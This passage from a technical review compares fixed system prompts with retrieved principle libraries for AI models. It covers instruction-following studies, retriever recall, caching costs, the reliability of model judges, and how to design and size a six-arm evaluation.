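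The researchers ran two versions of the method. One learned a single set of principles for the whole task. The other grouped the training texts into two or three clusters by their embeddings, learned a separate set for each cluster, and matched each new text to the set whose cluster centre was nearest. The researchers also added this routing to two rival methods, ProTeGi and PromptBreeder, which rewrite prompts more freely.

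They measured success by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged texts that deserved it) and recall *R* (the share of deserving texts that the classifier flagged):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

If 80 comments are hateful and a classifier flags 50 comments, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8 (40/50), its recall is 0.5 (40/80) and its F1 is 0.62. The table shows F1 with one set of principles or one prompt, then with routing.

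| Task | Constitutional Experts | ProTeGi | PromptBreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.12 → 0.15 |
| Toxic conversations | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| Breaches of OpenAI's content policy | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Hate speech | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| False political statements | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.56 |
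| Sarcasm in Arabic | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.22 |

Routing raised the average F1 of Constitutional Experts from 0.733 to 0.748, a relative gain of 2.0 percent. A plain prompt without learned principles averaged 0.53, so about 93 percent of the total improvement came from learning one good set of principles, and the rest came from routing. Comparing the routed system only with the plain prompt would not have shown how little routing contributed.

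The other methods benefited less consistently. Petridis and colleagues report an average gain of 9.1 percent for ProTeGi, but nearly all of it came from toxic conversations and sarcasm, and two of the six scores fell. They report a gain of 2.9 percent for PromptBreeder, but its average F1 in the table falls from 0.498 to 0.495. The average percentage change can be positive when average F1 falls because small increases in low scores are large in percentage terms. A rise from 0.12 to 0.15 counts as a gain of 25 percent.

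The comparison held the model, the training data and the learning method constant, but the routed version ran the learning process two or three times and ended up with more principles in total. The comparison also tested a coarse kind of selection, in which every text in a cluster gets the same set of principles. Most systems that use situated principles choose them afresh for each request. Petridis and colleagues suggest retrieving the most relevant principles from several sets, which would be closer to this, but they didn't test it.

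Classification tasks have an answer key, so the results don't depend on a model judge. They also resemble the scoring part of a critique step, where a model decides whether a draft breaks a principle. Classification is a poorer guide to writing answers, because a classifier chooses between two labels and can choose correctly even with the wrong principles. An open-ended answer may have to satisfy several principles at once, and if one is missing, the user may not get a necessary warning. The texts within each task were fairly similar, while a general assistant's requests vary far more, so routing might help an assistant more than it helped these classifiers. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 models in January 2024, and a current model might need less help from either design.

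### How many instructions a model can follow

The case for retrieval rests largely on evidence that models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68 percent of the words when there were 500, and models tended to favour the instructions that came first. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a steeper fall with far fewer instructions. When the only style instruction for a program was to limit the length of each line, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 did so 97 percent. With five more instructions, these rates dropped to 20 and 2 percent.

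Models have since become much better at IFScale. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in about May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models still scored 100 percent with 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words with lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. But as Arize acknowledges, including a word is a simple instruction, and success at it doesn't prove that a model can follow every other kind.

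Models still have trouble following harder instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, models wrote essays under rules on length, paragraphs, opening and closing words, and vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8 percent of essays with 10 rules, 75.0 percent with 20, 23.8 percent with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 91.9 percent with 10 rules to 1.9 percent with 80. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* used constraints such as avoiding a letter or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5, the strongest of 15 models, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

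These figures look worse than they are because an answer counts as a failure if it breaks even one instruction. If a model follows each of *k* instructions with probability *q*, and failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability *q*ᵏ. Sonnet 5's 23.8 percent at 40 rules corresponds to *q* = 0.965, or between one and two broken rules per essay on average. Independence is a reasonable assumption because failures were only weakly related in the tests with letters and sentences.

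More importantly, every instruction in these studies applies to every answer, whereas in a fixed system prompt with 300 principles, perhaps six apply to a given request. The model has to identify those six and ignore the others, rather than satisfy all 300 at once. Retrieval can remove the irrelevant principles, but if seven demanding ones apply to a request, the model must follow all seven under either design.

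The harm from irrelevant principles is therefore the better argument for retrieval, but the evidence for it is weaker. When Sun, Xu and Li gave their model all of Wikipedia's neutrality rules instead of only the applicable ones, it repaired five fewer sentences out of 107. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested packages of instructions for agents. Tasks with two or three packages improved by 19.0 percentage points over having none, while tasks with four or more improved by 10.1. Long, comprehensive documentation added 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact instructions. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the tasks with more material may simply have been harder to improve.

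### The case for showing everything

Current models can take in a few hundred principles. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash accept about a million tokens. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, five models answered questions about single facts in a long invented text, and all scored between 98 and 100 percent up to about 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell with longer texts, and at 128,000 tokens Claude Haiku answered only 38 percent correctly in one format. Applying a principle is harder than recalling a fact, but a prompt of 18,000 tokens is well within the range where recall is reliable.

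A prompt that contains every principle can't leave out the one that matters. To see what this is worth, let *r* be the probability that the retriever returns a principle that applies. Let *q*ₖ be the probability that the model follows it when it is one of a few, and *q*ₗ the probability when it is one of the whole library. If the model never follows a principle it hasn't received, retrieval gives better compliance only when

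*r* × *q*ₖ > *q*ₗ

If the model follows an applicable principle 97 percent of the time with a short list and 92 percent of the time with the full list, the retriever has to find at least 94.8 percent of the applicable principles to match the full list. That threshold is a little too strict for general principles such as honesty, which a model may follow without a reminder, but about right for a company's baggage policy.

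Few retrievers reach that level. Marcovitz (2026), in *Signals and Queries*, tested several on 36 airline policies and 254 points in simulated customer conversations. Parlant, the agent framework Marcovitz works on, normally asks a model whether each policy is relevant at each turn, and the test treated the model's judgments as the correct answers. Retrieving the 15 policies with the most similar embeddings found only about 66 percent of the relevant ones. Retrieving a fixed number of policies works badly here because some messages need many more than others.

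Marcovitz's own method trains a small classifier for each policy. A model writes ten messages that should trigger the policy and ten near misses that shouldn't. For a cancellation policy, one trigger is a request to cancel a flight to Chicago, and one near miss is a request to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The classifier learns weights **w** and a constant *b*, and scores the embedding **v** of the conversation:

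P(relevant) = 1/(1 + e^−(**w** · **v** + *b*))

With Google's embeddings, a low threshold, set to miss few relevant policies, gave 93 percent recall and 32 percent precision. Ordinary similarity with a low threshold did almost as well, with 93 percent recall and 31 percent precision. Replacing the invented messages with real turns from other conversations raised precision from 33.9 to 43.5 percent while keeping recall above 90 percent. No person checked the relevance verdicts, so these figures measure how well the classifiers imitate Parlant's model. At 93 percent recall, 7 percent of the policies that the model considered relevant would never reach the prompt.

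A fixed prompt is also easier to audit, since a retriever that picks six of 300 principles has about 960 billion possible selections. But an edit to a principle can be easier to test with retrieval. In a fixed prompt, the edit could affect any answer, so testers should repeat all their tests. With separate classifiers like Marcovitz's, the edit affects only the requests that retrieve that principle.

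### What 300 principles cost

Suppose a library has 300 principles of 60 tokens each. Putting them all in the prompt adds 18,000 tokens to every request, while retrieving six adds 360. By token count alone, the fixed prompt would cost 50 times as much.

Prompt caching removes most of this difference. The provider stores the processed form of text at the start of a prompt and charges much less when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 5 percent of the normal input price for cached text on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5 percent on Claude Fable 5.1. The table applies these prices to one request.

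| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal price per million input tokens | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Cached price per million input tokens | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| All 300 principles, no cache | $0.0720 | $0.1800 |
| All 300 principles, from the cache | $0.0036 | $0.0045 |
| Six retrieved principles, before the cost of the search | $0.0014 | $0.0036 |

The retrieved principles are billed at the normal price because they change from one request to the next. On Opus 5.5, retrieval saves about a fifth of a cent per request, or $2,160 per million requests. A 600-token answer would cost more than that even if its tokens were billed at the input price. On Fable 5.1, retrieval saves less than a tenth of a cent per request.

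These costs assume steady traffic. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, so the first request on Opus 5.5 costs $0.09. If 100 requests use the same stored text, the average is about $0.0045 each. If each request arrives after the cache has expired, each costs $0.09, and retrieval is more than 60 times cheaper. Retrieval would save a busy airline little money, but a small clinic whose assistant gets a few questions a day would save most of what it spends on principles.

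Retrieval can also cost more than it saves, depending on the method. An embedding search adds one cheap call and negligible arithmetic. Parlant instead asked a model about each policy, which took 36 calls and about 69,000 tokens per customer message. At that rate, checking 300 principles would take 575,000 tokens. Even at a twentieth of Opus 5.5's price per input token, this would cost about $0.115, or 32 times the cost of reading all 300 principles from the cache.

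### What developers do in practice

The large developers train their most general principles into the model, so these take up no space in the prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both revised in 2026, describe how their models should behave. But training has side effects that are hard to foresee. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how this changed their adherence to other values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted how training on one affected adherence to the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor (0.45). A developer therefore can't tell from a principle's wording what else training on it will change, whereas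 a principle in a prompt affects only the conversations that include it.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a safety specification and reason about them before it answers. To produce the training examples, a model saw the specification in its prompt, with full detail only for the category of risk that the request raised. The developers then removed the specification from the prompts and trained the new model on the reasoning and answers. The trained model selects principles for each request from what it has learned, without a retriever. Updates are slower because a new version of the specification requires more training.

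Developers increasingly load instructions for detailed procedures on demand. Anthropic introduced Skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard in December. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work* reports that Microsoft adopted the format within weeks. A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or templates. The agent always sees each skill's name and a short description, usually a few dozen tokens. It reads the full instructions, which may be thousands of tokens long, only when it decides that the skill applies.

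Li and colleagues tested skills written by people on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent and improved every combination. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8 to 12 points on the three combinations tested. This is strong evidence that good instructions help, but the study again compares instructions with no instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need controls of equal length, such as irrelevant text or plain documentation. A fixed prompt containing the same skills would also be a useful control.

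Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a more direct comparison. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested whether a coding agent could use features too new to be in its training data. The agent passed 53 percent of the tests with no documentation. It also passed 53 percent when the documentation was available as a skill, because it never opened the skill in 56 percent of cases. Telling it to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79 percent. Putting an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file the agent always sees, raised it to 100 percent.

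The published pass rates are all consistent with a set of 19 tests. If there were only 19, the index beat the skill with instructions by four tests. The tests also covered facts about software, not values. Still, they show a weakness of letting the agent decide when to look something up. Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the relevant skills, so the problem depends on the agent and the wording. In Vercel's tests, telling the agent to explore the project before opening the skill worked better than just insisting that it open the skill.

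### A fixed core with retrieved detail

The winning design in Vercel's test was a hybrid that always kept the index in the prompt. The index listed only the documents' locations, so the agent still had to open the ones it needed. Vercel compressed the index from 40 to 8 kilobytes without lowering the pass rate. An assistant with a principle library can work the same way, with a fixed core in every prompt and detailed principles added when they apply.

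The core should contain the principles that apply to nearly every request, such as being honest about uncertainty. Marcovitz found that broad policies on conduct were relevant all the time. Searching for them wastes effort, and if the retriever returns a fixed number of principles, the broad ones leave less room for specific ones. The core should also contain any principle whose omission could cause serious harm, even if it seldom applies. For example, a mental health service shouldn't rely on a similarity score to find its instructions for a user who mentions suicide.

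Instructions for resolving conflicts also belong in the fixed system prompt. *SIGMA* (2026), which concerns training models from a written specification, has a rule against settling a conflict by breaking whichever rule seems least important. The model must instead follow the document's order of priority. A retriever may return two conflicting principles without that order, because the order is unlikely to resemble the user's request.

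The core should come first in the prompt and the retrieved principles after it, so that the core stays in the cache. Suppose the core has 20 principles of 60 tokens each and an index that describes each of the 300 principles in ten tokens. That makes 4,200 cached tokens, which cost $0.0008 on Opus 5.5. Adding six retrieved principles brings the total to about $0.0023 per request, compared with $0.0036 for reading all 300 from the cache. The saving is small, so a hybrid is easier to justify when the library is too large for the prompt or when there is evidence that irrelevant principles make the answers worse.

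In Marcovitz's method, a policy stays in the prompt once it becomes relevant, so in a long conversation that moves from baggage to refunds to pets, the prompt gradually accumulates most of the library. Marcovitz recommends removing older policies after enough new ones have been added, and restoring them only if the customer raises the subject again. The method also evaluates each policy separately. If a refund policy requires an identity check, the retriever may find the refund policy but miss the one on identity checks, so someone has to record such links in the library.

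A fixed prompt alone is the better choice when there are a few dozen principles and most of them apply to most requests, as in a reading tutor for young children. It also suits a busy service with a few hundred principles if the model can ignore the irrelevant ones. Retrieval becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of principles or when principles that apply to different people contradict one another. For example, if an insurer that operates in 30 countries put every country's cancellation terms in one prompt, the model might confuse them. The insurer can instead keep its standards for honesty and privacy in the fixed prompt and look up the terms by the customer's country and policy number, which is more reliable than searching by similarity.

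## How large the reported gains are and how to test a pipeline

A team choosing between a fixed prompt and a retriever will find many published gains, but these come from very different comparisons.

| System | Compared with | Outcome | Sample | Judge | Fixed prompt with the same principles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide-Align, safety | No guidelines | Harmless answers | 939 requests | Trained classifier | No |
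| Guide-Align, general quality | No guidelines | Better answer | 103 questions, each judged twice | GPT-4 | No |
| SPRI, emotional support | Plain prompt | Agreement with psychologists' principles; empathy | 30 posts | GPT-4 | No |
| OPO | No rules | Correct choices | 5,122 questions | Answer key | No |
| Constitutional Experts | One learned set of principles | F1 | Six classification tasks | Answer key | Nearly |
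| Reflect | Whole constitution in the prompt | Score on each principle | 1,000 requests | GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| Reflect-Reasoning | Whole constitution in the prompt | Answer that follows the principles better | 490 requests (Tulu-3-8B) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes |

Reflect and Reflect-Reasoning don't select principles. Of the other systems in the table, only Constitutional Experts was compared with a strong fixed alternative, and its lead was small. SPRI's expert baseline used one fixed set of principles for every post and scored higher than SPRI on alignment, which measured agreement with that set.

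### From percentages to counts

On 939 requests, Guide-Align's half-point gain for GPT-3.5 amounts to about five answers, and its 2.1-point gain for GPT-4 to about 20.

The most favourable reading of GPT-3.5's result is that the guidelines fixed five answers and made none worse. If guidelines had no effect, each changed answer would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and all five would change in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent. So even on this reading, the result misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. For GPT-4, which went from 23 harmful answers to 3, the least favourable reading is that the guidelines fixed all 23 and made three others harmful. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 11,000 tests.

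Both calculations assume that the classifier labelled the answers correctly. If it mislabels one answer in a hundred, it makes about nine mistakes in each set of 939, which is nearly twice GPT-3.5's gain.

For results reported as wins and losses, a simple test is to leave out the ties and calculate

*z* = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

If neither system is better, *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. Vicuna with guidelines won 104 comparisons and lost 80, so *z* = 24/√184 = 1.77. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time (*p* = 0.08).

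The evidence is weaker still because Luo and colleagues counted two verdicts on each pair of answers, and these are not independent. If the second verdict always repeated the first, the real result would be 52 wins to 40, with *z* = 1.25 and *p* = 0.21. The truth probably lies between this case and full independence. GPT-3.5's 106 wins to 60 are stronger evidence, since halving them still gives 53 to 30, with *z* = 2.52 and *p* = 0.01.

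### Ceilings and relative gains

A system that rarely fails has little room to improve. GPT-3.5 could have gained at most 1.5 points on Guide-Align's safety test, however good the guidelines were. *Reflect* compares three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the twelve unusual principles, with a maximum score of 5.

| Model | Before critique | After critique | Gain | Share of the remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
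| GPT-4.1 | 4.854 | 4.927 | 0.073 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.554 | 4.652 | 0.098 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.096 | 4.606 | 0.510 | 56% |

The smallest model gained seven times as much as the largest, but both closed about half the gap to a perfect score. A team using a strong model should therefore test on requests that the model still gets wrong. The team should also take figures from a paper's tables where possible, since the text of *Reflect* puts GPT-4.1-mini's gain at less than 0.01.

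Relative gains can make an improvement look bigger than it is. Zhan and colleagues report that SPRI raised TruthfulQA scores by 24.76 percent for the three models that were not yet assistants. Those models started at around 44 percent, so the gain was 11 points. The same models scored only 2.2 points lower when trained on the answers written with six fixed principles in the prompt. That 2.2-point difference is the relevant figure for a team choosing between situated and fixed principles, though it may overstate SPRI's advantage because the six fixed principles had little to do with most of the requests.

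### Following the principles and giving a better answer

A higher score for following the inserted principles doesn't show that the answer is better. The parent who asked about a chore chart, for example, would probably have preferred the draft that didn't mention the Great Depression. *Reflect* did not try to measure which answers people prefer, and it says its judge probably favours answers that list every principle, which a good answer needn't do.

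Human raters can make the same mistake as the judge if they answer the same question. Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to check their judge and told them to consider only the principles when comparing answers. The votes are evidence of which answer better followed the principles, but not of which answer the raters would rather have received.

A separate test of ability can detect some side effects. On 500 exam questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.6 percent without principles and 85.8 percent with the twelve unusual principles in its prompt, whether or not the critique step followed. The difference is nine questions, which could be chance, and the model's score on school mathematics did not fall.

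It is harder to find out whether the people whose values went into a library would endorse the answers. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used data in which people scored pairs of answers on several criteria and also chose an overall winner. The researchers applied a strict rule, under which an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's choice 0.6 percent of the time when applied to that person's own scores, and 28.8 percent of the time when applied to other people's average scores for the same answers. Using one other person's scores instead of an average led to a similar increase, so averaging did not cause it.

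Approval from a panel of strangers is therefore weak evidence that a particular contributor would approve. A team that has collected values cards should show the model's answers to the people who supplied the values and ask whether it applied those values as they intended. Chen and colleagues did a partial version of this check with SPICA by having other members of each group rate the answers.

### How far to trust a model judge

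Model judges are most reliable when they have an answer key. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o was given the correct answer in its prompt and graded responses against it. On a sample of 235 responses, it agreed with one human grader 90 percent of the time and with another 86 percent. The two humans agreed with each other 96 percent of the time.

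Without an answer key, a judge may agree closely with human raters on one task and only weakly on another. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o rated answers on ten values. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.748 with those of human raters, almost the same as the 0.760 between humans. But in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between a judge and the average of three human raters was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for an outreach task and 0.156 for inventing acronyms.

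Safety depends on the kind of request. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For English answers about violence, crime and similar harms, the judges agreed on safety 92 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions, they agreed 74 percent of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe because it treated any such advice from a model as unsafe, while the other judges rated most of them safe. On cultural sensitivity, alpha was 0.03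 for the first group of requests and 0.19 for the second.

The researchers also read a sample of verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rated one answer safe in English but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because the answer lacked warnings. It was generally better at identifying suitable content than at detecting omissions. A judge with this weakness will score answers too leniently on principles that require a warning or a clarifying question.

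The difference between raw and corrected agreement also matters for *Reflect*'s check against 50 human raters. The judge and the humans agreed on whether an answer violated a principle 89 percent of the time for one constitution and 81 percent for the other. The humans agreed with each other 85 and 80 percent of the time. But most answers violate few principles, so raters could often agree by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 10 percent of cases as violations would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

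On the five-point scale, the judge's scores for the twelve-principle constitution differed from the human scores by 0.71 points on average, about seven times GPT-4.1-mini's gain from the critique. Random errors of this size would largely average out over 6,000 scores, but a consistent preference for answers that list the principles would still bias the average.

Bell and colleagues' data show that judges are least reliable when the answers are close in quality. On general principles that the model had not seen in training, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human majority in 97 percent of comparisons between Reflect-Reasoning and the prompt alone. Agreement fell to 61 percent when Reflect-Reasoning was compared with prompted Reflect, which was harder to beat. On financial principles, the figures were 100 and 47 percent. The samples were small (15 to 29 items each), and the human raters also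 disagreed more on the close comparisons. Answers produced with retrieval and with a good fixed prompt are likely to be close in quality too.

The judge also overstated the lead. On the general principles, people preferred Reflect-Reasoning in 76.0 percent of individual votes, while the judge preferred it 90.7 percent of the time. Counting only the majority verdict on each item raised the human figure to 88.6 percent, because this discards the minority votes. Testers should therefore report individual votes as well.

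Using several judges may not solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their shared pattern differed from human judgment. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human raters more closely than one large judge did. It also describes two common biases: the order of the answers affects judges' ratings, and judges rate their own writing higher. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the order bias.

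Repeating a judgment measures only its consistency, so a tester also needs human ratings of the same answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a design with both. Two judges each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people served as annotators.

Judges also need a rule for conflicts between principles. Pan and colleagues gave six open models exact scores on each criterion and told them not to declare a winner if each answer scored higher on at least one criterion. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts when reasoning was turned off. With reasoning turned on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

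But reasoning can't supply a priority that the instructions omit. When GPT-6.1-sol compared actual answers using criteria with no stated priority, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. A tester should give the judge an order of priority and allow it to answer "undecided".

### A test with six arms

A team can find out what its own pipeline contributes by answering the same requests in six ways, known as arms.

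| Arm | Principles in the prompt | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Whether principles help at all |
| Fixed | The whole set, identical for every request | Whether selection beats a fixed prompt |
| Random | As many as the retriever returns, drawn at random | Whether the retriever's choices matter |
| Retrieved | The retriever's choices | How the pipeline performs |
| Generated | New ones that a model writes for the request | Whether the library is worth maintaining |
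| Oracle | Those that people chose as right for the request | How much a better retriever could add |

All six arms should use the same model and settings, and the fixed arm should get as much compute as the retrieved arm. If the library is too large for a prompt, the fixed arm should contain the best short list the team can write. Two people should independently choose the oracle principles before seeing any answers, because an answer can make a principle look relevant in hindsight.

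The requests should come from real traffic, with extra examples of rare but serious types and some that no principle fits.

Raters should first see only the request and two answers in random order, without the principles, the critique or the name of the arm, and say which answer they would rather the user received. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* similarly hid the source model, the experimental condition and the judge's scores from its raters. After choosing, raters should see the principles and mark violations. If people prefer one arm's answers but another arm's have fewer violations, the principles probably need rewriting.

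The team should report error rates for each type of request, because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary requests and 100 about medical emergencies. The fixed prompt gives acceptable answers to 720 of the ordinary requests and 90 of the emergencies, or 81.0 percent overall. Retrieval gives acceptable answers to 756 of the ordinary requests and 70 of the emergencies, which raises the overall rate to 82.6 percent but triples the number of failures in emergencies, from 10 to 30.

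Cost per answer should include the search, any model calls that select or write principles, and revisions. If *c* is the cost per answer and *q* the share of acceptable answers, each additional acceptable answer costs

(*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)

For example, if a fixed prompt costs 0.4 cents per answer and gives acceptable answers 80 percent of the time, while retrieval costs 1.0 cent and does so 83 percent of the time, each additional acceptable answer costs 0.6/0.03 = 20 cents. That would be cheap for a medical service but possibly too expensive for a recipe assistant.

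### How many requests the test needs

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If the arms were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 54 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) that at least one comparison would look significant at the 5 percent level. The comparisons overlap, so this figure is rough, but the team should still name its main comparison in advance. For most teams, this will be retrieved principles against fixed ones.

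Suppose retrieval really wins 55 percent of decisive comparisons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the 5 percent level, the team needs

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection, and 0.05 is the distance from an even split. If a tenth of comparisons end in ties, the test needs about 870 requests. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more.

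| True win rate | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Guide-Align's 184 decisive comparisons for Vicuna would therefore have been just about enough to detect a 60 percent win rate, even if they had all been independent.

Asking several people about the same request makes each verdict more reliable, but it isn't a substitute for testing more requests. With three raters per request and two minutes per judgment, 870 requests take 87 hours. At $21 an hour, the minimum Bell and colleagues paid, this costs about $1,800. A team that can't afford this for every comparison could use human raters for the main comparison and check a model judge against their votes before using it for the others.

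A test can miss rare failures. If a test of *n* requests finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). For example, a pipeline that passes a test of 300 requests that mention suicide could still fail on about 1 percent of such requests.

### Warning signs in the logs

After launch, the team should log every request with the selected principles, their scores, the library version, the answer and the cost. Several patterns deserve investigation:

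- The retriever keeps returning the same few principles. If *p*ᵢ is principle *i*'s share of all retrievals, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ² gives the effective number of principles in use. When one principle accounts for half of all retrievals and ten others for 5 percent each, that number is only 3.6, even if the library has 300 entries. A principle that really does apply to most requests belongs in the fixed prompt.
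- Some principles never appear. Their conditions may be too narrow, or their wording may be too far from the way users write.
- Rephrasing a request changes the selection. The team can test this by having a model paraphrase a sample of requests every week.
- The retriever returns principles even when all the scores are low, which suggests that the minimum score isn't working.
- Removing the retrieved principles hardly changes the answers. Either the model is ignoring them or it would have followed them anyway.
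- Answers get longer or begin to name the principles. Both changes may please a model judge without helping the user.
- The critique step revises nearly everything or almost nothing, so its threshold isn't separating good drafts from bad ones.
- The judge's scores rise while users complain more, repeat their questions or leave sooner.

A change in traffic can cause some of these patterns, as when an airline's customers all ask about the same storm. To check for this, the team can keep a few hundred requests with known oracle principles and rerun them after every change to the library, the retriever or the model. If the results on this set hold steady while the live logs change, users' requests have probably changed, and the library may need new principles for them.
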